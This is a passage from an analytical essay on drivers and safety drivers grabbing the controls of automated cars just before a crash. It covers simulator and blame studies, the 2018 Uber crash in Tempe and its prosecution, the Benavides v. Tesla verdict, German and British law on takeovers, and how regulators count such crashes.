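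In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, every driver had 5.15 seconds between the oncoming car's first sideways movement and the collision. Only that car's path differed. For one group it crossed the lane completely, which left room on the side it had come from, and 2 of 21 drivers crashed. For another group it stayed near the centre line, which left room by the kerb, and 1 of 21 crashed. For the remaining 22 drivers it headed straight at them down the middle of the lane, and 19 crashed. These drivers braked, swerved to either side, or started one swerve and reversed it. Three got past by steering towards the centre of the road without braking.

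The drivers who crashed were plainly trying to escape, but they could not reliably predict where the other car would go. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (Schumann et al., 2025) reproduced the high crash rate with a computer model of a driver who faces the same uncertainty, although the model was developed partly on these data. The simulator was fairly basic and nobody was in real danger, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the crash rates.

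### Rules and choices

Safety drivers are trained to hold a position that lets them act late. Uber instructed its test operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to intervene in emergencies, according to btw.media (2026). A foot already above the pedal has only a few centimetres to travel, so a safety driver can press the brake before a crash when an owner with both feet on the floor could not.

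It is less clear whether training also makes people act in hopeless cases. The safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had trained for anything from a few weeks to several months. One man's manager told him to take over as soon as anything felt wrong, while another's company asked its drivers to hold back, because an early takeover hides what the car would have done. Most followed such guidance in ordinary traffic but said they forgot about it in an emergency. "I am unable to give any thought to the company's requirements," one explained. If that is accurate, company rules influence drivers mostly when there is time to spare, and something else determines what they do in an emergency.

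A deliberate choice in the last second looks even less likely. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate how much they would gain or lose by following or rejecting an automated car's suggestions in different situations. They weighted these ratings by how often the car was right to calculate the best choice by drivers' own standards, then ran two simulator studies with 54 people in each. When people had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices came close to the best one. With less time, they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding the possible collision whatever the car suggested. Participants were responding to suggestions rather than judging a car that was already swerving or braking, so the 3.5-second figure may not carry over exactly, but one second is far below it.

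People can decide beforehand to take control, however, and then they need no time to deliberate. Of the 26 safety drivers, 21 told Chu and colleagues that in a risky situation they preferred to take control even if the car's decision might be the right one. One said he would still override the car after its decisions had proved him wrong many times.

### Goalkeepers and action bias

A policy of always acting resembles action bias, a tendency to act when doing nothing would serve as well or better. The best-known evidence comes from *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli and colleagues, 2007), which examined 286 penalty kicks from top football leagues and championships. A goalkeeper has to commit at about the moment of the kick. The goalkeepers dived to one side for all but 18 of the kicks, although 29% of the kicks went to the centre. They saved 13% of the kicks when they dived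 and 33% when they stayed in the centre. The researchers suggest that because diving is the norm, a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still than to one who dived.

The gap between 13% and 33% is uncertain because the larger figure represents only six saves out of 18, and two fewer would bring it down to 22%. The goalkeepers who stayed were also lucky, or good at reading the kicker, because ten of their 18 kicks came down the centre, and they saved six of those. If only 29% of kicks had come to the centre, as in the sample as a whole, they would have saved about 17% of all kicks at the same rate, not far above the 13% for diving. If goalkeepers stood still more often, kickers would also aim for the corners, and the advantage would shrink. Diving may also be a reasonable choice for a goalkeeper who wants to please the crowd.

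Drivers resemble goalkeepers in that both have to commit before they know what will happen, and both have an obvious thing to do. But nobody else makes the save if a goalkeeper stands still, whereas a computer may already be braking for a driver who does nothing. Inaction can therefore be a much better option in an automated car than in goal. A bad swerve can also kill someone in the next lane, which is far worse than conceding a goal. Goalkeepers face penalties often enough to learn which choice works best, but hardly any driver has enough crashes to learn from. The study makes it plausible that people favour action even with long practice and a lot at stake, but it can't show how strongly drivers do so, or whether they are wrong to.

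### Acting without knowing

They may not be wrong. Nobody at the wheel can be sure that a crash is unavoidable, and action sometimes helps. Let *p* be the probability that the car has missed the hazard, *G* the benefit of acting if it has, and *L* the harm done by acting if the car was coping. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or in other words when

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

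If a needless takeover does a quarter as much harm as a needed one does good, the driver should act whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the car has missed the hazard. In the rapid approaches that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the car's data on the vehicle ahead were faulty about 30% of the time. That would exceed the threshold, but the sample contains only cases in which the driver took over.

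Nobody works this out with a second to go, but a habit can be reasonable without any calculation if it succeeds often enough. The argument is also a reason not to judge drivers by results. The three drivers who escaped in Johnson and colleagues' hardest scenario had guessed correctly what the oncoming car would do. If it had turned back into its own lane, the researchers point out, those three would have crashed and several of those who crashed would have escaped.

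The argument is weakest when the car is already braking fully. Suppose the car is doing 72 km/h when it starts braking at 8 m/s², about the limit for its tyres. The driver then presses the brake pedal, which switches off the automation, and brakes at only 5 m/s². For simplicity, the figures in the table are for a switch-off right at the start of braking.

| | Obstacle 30 m ahead | Obstacle 20 m ahead |
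|---|---|---|
| Car keeps braking at 8 m/s² | Stops 5 m short | Hits at 32 km/h |
| Driver takes over at 5 m/s² | Hits at 36 km/h | Hits at 51 km/h |

In the first column, the takeover causes a crash, and in the second, it makes an unavoidable crash much worse. The harm depends on the car's design. If the car keeps braking on its own when the driver presses the pedal, the takeover does no harm. But of the 26 safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed, 23 had worked with systems that shut down once the driver took control.

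Braking at 8 m/s² throws drivers hard against their seat belts, and that evidence should bring *p* close to zero within a few tenths of a second. After that, they have little reason to take over to brake. They may still have reason to steer, because at high speed a swerve into a lane they know is clear might still work, and a car that is only braking may not attempt it.

The view through the windscreen, however, gives no such reassurance. Looming falls only when the car is slowing more than twice as hard as it must to avoid the crash. When a stationary obstacle is too close for the car to stop, the car cannot brake that hard, so the driver sees the obstacle's image grow faster and faster until impact, even if the car is doing everything right. If accumulation models are correct, the evidence for pressing the brake also keeps growing, even though the driver can feel from the seat belt that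 the brakes are already on. Someone who grabs the controls at that point could be acting on a habit that served them well in the cars they drove before.

### What is known about safety drivers

It is plausible that safety drivers tend to grab the controls in hopeless cases, but there is little direct evidence for it. Most of it comes from interviews by Chu and colleagues (2022), which show that some safety drivers expect to act even when it is useless, but not how often anyone has done so. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals, and most still worked as safety drivers. A safety driver also has good reason not to tell an interviewer that he would sit and watch, though one did admit that it is sometimes too late to take over. Chu and colleagues also note that their results conflict with those of Trende and colleagues (2019), whose participants tended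 to accept the automated system's suggestion in time-critical situations.

Individual crashes add little evidence. In Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the operator looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, according to btw.media. She had been looking at her phone, so her late takeover doesn't show what an attentive safety driver does when a crash is unavoidable. Some drivers also watch a hazard develop and never act.

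A better test would take test-vehicle crashes that were already unavoidable a second before impact and count how many of the safety drivers touched the controls in that second. That share would need to be compared with the share for ordinary drivers, which is around 90% among those who saw a rear-end crash coming. A similar figure for safety drivers would suggest that they react as almost everyone does to an imminent crash, and that their training and employer have little to do with it.

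## What the law asks of the person at the wheel

The Tempe crash, in which a safety driver turned the wheel far too late, led to the best-known criminal case about supervising an automated car. The driver pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on the hard legal questions, but investigators recovered an unusually detailed record of the last six seconds.

### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 70 km/h through Tempe, Arizona. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The times below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport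 accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label alternates between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other"; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Label changes to "bicycle"; car recognises an emergency but withholds braking |
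| About 1 | Safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Car sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Safety driver steers left, which switches off the automation; 63 km/h |
| 0.7 after impact | Safety driver brakes |

The car never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement. It kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

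Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they programmed the car to withhold braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It gave no warning during that second. If braking at 7 m/s², the hardest the software allowed, could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to below 30 km/h, although a separate limit on how quickly braking could increase would have removed much of that benefit.

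Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the automation was on, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

When Vasquez turned the wheel, the car was about 35 centimetres from Herzberg, too late for steering to make a difference. She turned it 0.18 seconds after the alert, which is very quick for a response to a sound, so she was probably reacting to what she had seen when she looked up.

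Watching the road would have given her much more time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would then have had a clear view of Herzberg under adequate street lighting. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. That limit looks too strict. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time available, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at a steady speed. A driver could have started braking fully as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact, nearly three seconds after the bend, and still stopped in time.

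### The prosecution

Prosecutors first considered whether to charge Uber. The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 that county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She returned the question of other charges to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night, because the video probably misrepresented it.

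Fox Business' *Safety driver in autonomous Uber crash charged with negligent homicide* reports that a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in August 2020 and that she pleaded not guilty. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Under Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023), she also had to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The court left the offence "undesignated", so it could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

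In Arizona a person commits endangerment by recklessly exposing someone else to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury (FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 13. Criminal Code § 13-1201. Endangerment; classification*). Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it, while criminal negligence, the standard in the original charge, means failing to notice one. So in her plea she admitted a more culpable state of mind but a less serious result. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that her conduct caused Herzberg's death, as negligent homicide would have required, but only that it created the risk. No one had to settle whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash.

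The court punished Vasquez for her inattention, and her late grab of the wheel played no visible part. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The NTSB found that she had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no input from her at the time.

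Her lawyers also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber had moved from two operators to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB criticised that decision and found that supervisors rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing camera. It still named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. By law, the NTSB does not assign fault, and nobody may use its report as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

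Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, thinks in *Death By Uber 4* that the agency assigned blame anyway. He agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but objects to its conclusion. The report explains at length that people are poor at watching a reliable machine for rare failures, and that their attention predictably declines. Vasquez had completed the route about 70 times without serious trouble. Green argues that if her lapse was the normal result of the job Uber gave her, then Uber was a more important cause, because it had the time, knowledge and money to prevent the lapse. He suspects that the NTSB chose her because she was the last person who could have changed the outcome. He also finds the agency inconsistent, since Herzberg's decision to cross and the software's failure also came just before the crash. He says the NTSB left the software's failure out of its list of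 causes.

The criticism of the ranking is persuasive. When several causes were all necessary, choosing one as the "probable cause" depends on what the investigator wants to change, even though the term sounds like a finding of fact. An agency that mainly wanted to improve test programmes could have put Uber first on the same evidence.

Green goes further, claiming that her looking away "had no effect on the outcome" because hardly any supervisor would have avoided a person in dark clothes approaching from the side at night. The evidence for that is much weaker. A police officer driving the same car saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 194 metres. The officer was driving at only 8 km/h and knew somebody would be there, but that is more than twice the distance the car had left after the bend. Even a late reaction would have reduced the impact speed. Green also faults the car for not giving the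 driver a timely takeover request, as a Level 3 system should. But Uber told its safety drivers to watch the road and intervene without being asked, so the missing request is better evidence about Uber's design than about her duty.

### The Level 2 driver

The private driver of a Level 2 car has that same duty to watch the road. The law generally treats the system as equipment, much like cruise control, so the person at the wheel is still driving when the system controls the steering and speed. According to NHPR, California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after his car ran a red light on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and killed two people. It was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using such a system.

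Even when a driver is criminally responsible for a crash, the manufacturer can still be held partly liable in a civil claim. The leading example is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

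McGee had overridden the cruise control, which was set to 72 km/h, by pressing the accelerator to go faster, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025). *Benavides v. Tesla*, a CarComplaints article on the verdict, reports that Tesla argued this made Autopilot irrelevant to the crash. On that view, a driver who overrides the system's command becomes responsible for whatever follows.

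Judge Beth Bloom sent the case to a jury. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but she held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel (2025)). She also allowed a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual that owners read on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, her opinion mentions a 2016 Tesla video in which viewers are told that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

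In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

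The verdict shows that an override needn't end the manufacturer's liability. It doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave the override, because juries assign percentages of fault without explaining them. McGee also wasn't taking over in an emergency when he pressed the accelerator. He was speeding while he looked for a phone, and jurors might well be more lenient with a driver who saw the danger and pressed the wrong pedal.

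Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, challenges only the $200 million in punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). If only that argument succeeds, the jury's division of fault will stand. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the whole verdict thrown out, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Its latest entry is dated 9 July 2026, and no decision appears to have followed.

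Electrek reports that a bill to change the rules for later cases died in a Florida legislative committee in March 2026. It would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. Its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Germany and Britain

A person using a Level 3 system is allowed to look away from the road, so the law has to define when they must look back. Germany and Britain define this differently.

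Under section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, the driver of a highly automated car may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. The driver must take over without undue delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when the driver recognises, or ought to recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The person who switches the system on still counts as the driver while the car drives itself. If the car injures someone, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver can show otherwise, and the car's keeper is liable regardless of fault.

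The duty to act on obvious circumstances covers failures that a system may not detect in itself. If snow starts to cover the lane markings and the car begins to wander, a German driver must act without waiting for a signal. The words "ought to recognise" are hard to apply, because a person who is lawfully watching a film sees little of the road, and much that looks obvious in court afterwards was not obvious to them at the time. The wording also concerns the conditions for using the system, so it fits snow or a broken sensor better than a car that is working within its limits but fails to detect a lorry.

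Britain's official law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, proposed a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person who sits at the controls of a self-driving car without driving it. In their first consultation paper, in 2018, they asked whether it should be a crime for a user-in-charge who knows of a risk of serious injury to fail to take reasonable steps to avert it.

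Such an offence seems clearly justified when someone watches their car head for a child and doesn't press the pedal that would stop it. The offence would also have been narrower than the German duty, since it would have applied only to people who actually knew of the danger. But that knowledge would have been difficult to prove. A prosecutor would have had to show what a person understood in a second or two, and on video a user-in-charge who froze, or who trusted the car to brake, would look much the same as one who didn't care.

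By their final report in January 2022, the Commissions had decided against a general duty to intervene. A user-in-charge should have to respond only to a transition demand, the British term for a takeover request. This follows from their definition of self-driving, which requires a car to be safe without a person monitoring it. A car that relies on its passenger to notice its mistakes does not meet that standard. A person who fails to respond to a demand in time becomes responsible for what the car does next, and the car has to reduce the danger itself, for instance by stopping.

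A person who takes control may immediately commit an offence that the system has made inevitable. For example, the car may drive too fast towards a red light and hand over when it is already too late to stop before the line. Recommendation 47 proposed a defence for people in this position, where the system had created the problem and a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence. The defence matters most for offences such as speeding or running a red light, which don't depend on carelessness. A charge of careless driving already compares the driver with a competent and careful one in the same circumstances, who could not have stopped in time either.

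Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The exceptions include the period after a transition demand has run out. The Act does not make it a crime to fail to act on a known danger. No court has yet decided how far to protect someone in the first second of manual control. British drivers cannot rely on the immunity yet, because the government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

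Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an older law that is already in force, the insurer pays the victims when a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself. A takeover just before impact should not by itself defeat a victim's claim, even if the insurer argues that the car was no longer driving itself, because the Act also covers accidents that the automated car only partly caused.

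### Duty and ability

These rules rest on an old moral principle that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply it to the person in a self-driving car in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They argue that we can blame someone for failing to prevent a crash only if we suppose that the person could have seen it coming and done something about it. In a fully autonomous car, crashes would be rare and come with little warning, and few people could stay attentive for months in case of one. If the car also drives better than its user, an intervention might do more harm than good.

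Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also argue that a duty to supervise would deny the cars to people who can't drive, such as blind people, who stand to gain the most from them. They do accept such a duty while the cars still need supervision. After that, they would have users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, because everyone who uses such a car exposes others to a small risk. On this view, a user can owe a share of the compensation without having done anything wrong in the crash.

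One objection is that people can lose an ability through their own fault. A drunk driver may be unable to stop in time, but we blame him for drinking before he drove. Vasquez could do nothing useful 0.02 seconds before impact, and probably could not have avoided the crash once she looked up, but she could have been watching the road five seconds earlier. Her inability to act therefore excuses the failed grab but not the earlier inattention.

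Nobody can pay attention through all 70 uneventful laps, as Green would answer, but a safety driver can choose to look at the road at any given moment. Putting a programme on a phone is also deliberate, unlike letting one's mind wander. It may be fairest to hold the safety driver responsible for choosing a distraction, and the employer responsible for a job in which some lapses are certain and nothing catches them. Arizona's courts dealt only with the driver's responsibility.

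Another reply to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin is that the duty makes people more able to meet it, because they will try harder to stay alert if they face punishment. Uber's experience gives this limited support. The company banned phones at the wheel and could dismiss anyone who broke the rule, yet in the eleven months to February 2018 it caught 18 safety drivers breaking it, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because it rarely checked the recordings, there were probably more. After the crash, Uber returned to two people in each car and installed a camera that alerts the driver after several seconds of looking away. The NTSB welcomed both changes, which rely less on drivers' fear of punishment.

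If the person at the wheel has no duty, nobody may also answer for the crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's insurance scheme would pay the victims, but it would not hold anyone to account for a reckless design. The worry seems reasonable given the Tempe crash, where the only criminal conviction was of the person in the car, even though the NTSB had found fault with the company at length.

### Taking control in the last second

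Whether a last-second takeover shifts legal responsibility to the person depends mostly on who was responsible beforehand. In a Level 2 car, the driver was responsible all along, so the takeover shifts nothing. A safety driver with a duty to watch the road is in much the same position, at least if other courts follow Arizona's approach. Vasquez's steering turned off the automation, so in a narrow sense a human was driving when the car hit Herzberg, but neither the prosecutors nor the NTSB relied on that.

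The British scheme could make a real difference to the user of a Level 3 system. A user who sees a danger and does nothing keeps the immunity, provided there has been no transition demand, but one who grabs the wheel becomes the driver. On paper, this gives a cautious user a reason not to intervene. Recommendation 47 would only partly remove that incentive, since the driver would still have to show that the system had caused the problem. German law creates the opposite incentive, because a driver who ignores an obvious failure is already in breach of a duty. Users may not think about any of this with a second left.

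Courts in Britain and the United States have long made allowances for people in an emergency, under what English lawyers call the "agony of the moment" and Americans call the sudden emergency doctrine. They judge someone who has to act at once by what a reasonable person might do under that pressure, even if another choice would have worked better. A supervising driver who swerves when braking would have been wiser could rely on this. The allowance doesn't extend to people whose own carelessness created the emergency, so it would help an attentive driver whose car suddenly veered but would do little for one who had been looking at a phone.

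If the driver takes over just before a crash, the manufacturer can say that the automation was off at impact, which may be true but misleading. To help settle such disputes, German law requires highly automated cars to record the time and place of each change of control and each request to take over.

### How regulators count these crashes

Accident statistics raise the same problem. If a regulator counted only crashes in which the automation was on at impact, it would miss a crash where the driver switched the automation off by turning the wheel in the last fiftieth of a second, as in Tempe. It would miss many more crashes involving private drivers of Level 2 cars, because braking commonly switches the assistance off and most drivers who see a crash coming brake.

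In the United States, NHTSA avoids this with a time window. Its 2021 order, amended in 2025, requires companies to report crashes above a certain severity if the automated driving or Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. Tesla uses a shorter window in its published safety figures, counting a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of impact.

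The window matters because automated systems often switch off just before a crash. In 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles and similar obstacles at the roadside. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Some critics saw this as a sign that Tesla designed the software to switch off so the company could escape blame. The finding doesn't establish a motive, and switching off this late wouldn't keep a crash out of the statistics, because the crash would still fall within both windows.

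The fact that a crash falls within either window does not establish its cause. At 116 km/h a car covers 161 metres in five seconds and almost a kilometre in 30. The 30-second window will therefore include some drivers who took over calmly and then made an unrelated mistake, but a regulator can review and discard those cases. The five-second window can miss a driver who takes over from a struggling system, tries to control the car for six or seven seconds and then crashes. That crash belongs in any study of takeovers, but a researcher who had only the five-second count would not know about it.

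## Whether fear of blame changes the decision

A last-second takeover seldom changes who is legally responsible for a crash, but drivers may not know that, and they may fear an employer or the victim's family as much as a court. Perhaps they grab the controls partly so that nobody can say they just sat there. As an argument, the idea looks like this:

1. People blame a driver who does nothing before a crash.
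2. People are more lenient with a driver who tries to prevent it.
3. Drivers know this.
4. Drivers have time to act on it.
5. Therefore, drivers sometimes grab the controls partly to protect themselves from blame.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that fear of blame changes the decision. Someone about to hit a lorry already has a reason to grab the controls, so fear of blame matters only if it causes takeovers that fear of the crash would not.

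### Blame for doing nothing

People readily blame a driver who fails to act, even one who had little chance of helping. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people with driving licences read about a crash. In the story, a partially automated car has driven well for a long time when danger suddenly arises and the car prompts its driver, Robyn, to take over. Robyn doesn't manage to, and the car crashes.

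The story came in five versions, and each participant read one. In the first, Robyn was paying attention. In the others, Robyn's attention had lapsed for either a few seconds or several minutes, because of either the car's entertainment system or mind-wandering. Participants rated how aware Robyn was, how able to deal with the situation, and how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were, on scales from 0 to 100. Twelve people failed the attention checks, which left 238.

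Robyn got about 10 points more blame when distracted than when attentive. In the researchers' statistical model, the car got roughly 65 points less blame than Robyn, and its manufacturer roughly 56 points less. Neither the length nor the cause of the distraction made a clear difference.

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the danger and less able to avoid it, but this hardly reduced the blame they gave. When they rated Robyn 10 points less able, they gave only about 0.7 points less blame, with an uncertainty range from 0.7 points more to 2.3 points less. Most of their explanations were that Robyn had chosen to use the car, knew or should have known that it needed supervision, and had failed to supervise it. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions, blamed Robyn less.

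Equal blame seems harsh on a driver whose mind wandered, because mind wandering is not a choice. However, no participant saw two versions side by side, and the study was small and could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points between the two causes. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 never or rarely drove a partially automated car, so many may not have known how hard it is to supervise one.

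People who might one day supervise automated vehicles seem to take a similar view. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a future self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary trip, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the driving system or its maker, and five the fire department. For an emergency trip, 19 chose the crew. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility.

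The sample is tiny, and the questionnaire did not describe the crash or specify whether anyone could have intervened. The answers therefore show what these staff think a crew's job is, not how they would judge a particular person who had no time to act.

People do give some weight to whether a human could control the car. According to Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that people hold humans less responsible as cars become more automated, partly because the humans seem to have less control. In a later study (2024), though, people still held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, in part because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the harm. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted the blame to the car or its maker when the driver had no means of overriding the car. People seem to care much more about whether someone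 in that seat could intervene in principle than about whether this driver could have done so in the time available. A supervising driver always has a wheel and pedals, and so escapes little of the blame.

Sun and colleagues (2025) analysed social media comments on automated-vehicle crashes and found that people blamed the driving systems and the publicity for the vehicles, as well as the driver.

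### Blame for taking over

Robyn didn't touch the controls in any of the five versions, so those results can't show whether trying to intervene would have reduced Robyn's blame. The best-known study that includes a human intervention suggests that a bad intervention draws more blame than not intervening.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments on cars with two drivers: a main driver, and a second one who watches for mistakes and corrects them. In the first experiment, either driver could be a person or a computer. Each of 786 Americans read two stories about one such car. In one story, the main driver is on a safe course, but the second driver swerves into another lane and kills a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver heads for a pedestrian, and the second driver fails to swerve into an empty lane. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each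 had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The table shows the average combined ratings, rounded to whole points out of 100, from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Main driver and second driver | Error | Blame for second driver | Blame for main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, person | Second driver swerves needlessly | 87 | 16 |
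| Computer, person | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |
| Person, person | Second driver swerves needlessly | 84 | 21 |
| Person, person | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 74 | 74 |
| Computer, computer | Second driver swerves needlessly | 81 | 22 |
| Computer, computer | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 69 | 68 |

The first two rows are the closest to a supervised car. Participants gave the person 87 points for a harmful intervention and 73 for a missed one. In a second experiment, with 779 people, the scores were 83 and 70. Someone driving an ordinary car alone also got more points for swerving into a pedestrian (85) than for failing to swerve away from one (76). The researchers mainly examined how people divide blame within each story, but the gap between the two errors is large and appears in both experiments. It is also evidence against the self-protection argument, which depends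 on people being more lenient with a driver who acts.

However, the person in the experiment took over a car that was doing nothing wrong and steered it into somebody. A driver who grabs the wheel just before an unavoidable crash is trying to save lives, and most people would probably judge that less harshly.

The third experiment suggests that people may blame a driver no more for a disastrous swerve than for inaction if the swerve had an understandable purpose. Its stories were dilemmas. A person who intervened in a computer-driven car, swerving to save one pedestrian but killing five others, got 38 points. A person who failed to swerve when swerving would have saved five people and killed one got 42. But ratings were much lower overall in these stories, where somebody dies whatever the driver does, so they can be compared only loosely with those from the earlier experiments.

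A little algebra shows why this matters. Let *q*₀ be the chance of a crash if the driver leaves the car alone and *q*₁ the chance if the driver takes over. Let *b*₀ and *b*₁ be the blame for a crash in each case. Taking over lowers the driver's expected blame when *q*₁*b*₁ is less than *q*₀*b*₀, or

*q*₁/*q*₀ < *b*₀/*b*₁

With 73 for *b*₀ and 87 for *b*₁, the right-hand side is 0.84, so a driver who cared only about blame should take over if doing so would cut the chance of a crash by more than 16%. If the crash is certain either way, the left-hand side is 1, and the same driver should not take over. Taking over before an unavoidable crash reduces the driver's blame only if *b*₁ is smaller than *b*₀, meaning that people blame a driver less for trying and failing to prevent a crash than for not trying. A researcher could test this by giving people two accounts of the same unavoidable crash,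 one in which the driver grabs the wheel and one in which the driver doesn't. Neither Beckers's team nor Awad's made that comparison.

Real crashes offer little evidence that drivers are judged more leniently for trying to avoid the collision. The Tempe driver turned the wheel late, but this did not visibly help her, and a professor criticized how the driver at Tongling braked and steered. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that people who investigate a crash may disregard a late attempt or criticize it.

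### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) offers an influential explanation of why people who supervise machines get blamed when the machines fail. A car's crumple zone folds in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation, whether by accident or by design.

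Her main examples predate self-driving cars. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level. A reading from another tank misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks, although the plant's managers had tolerated clogged filters and tested valves inadequately.

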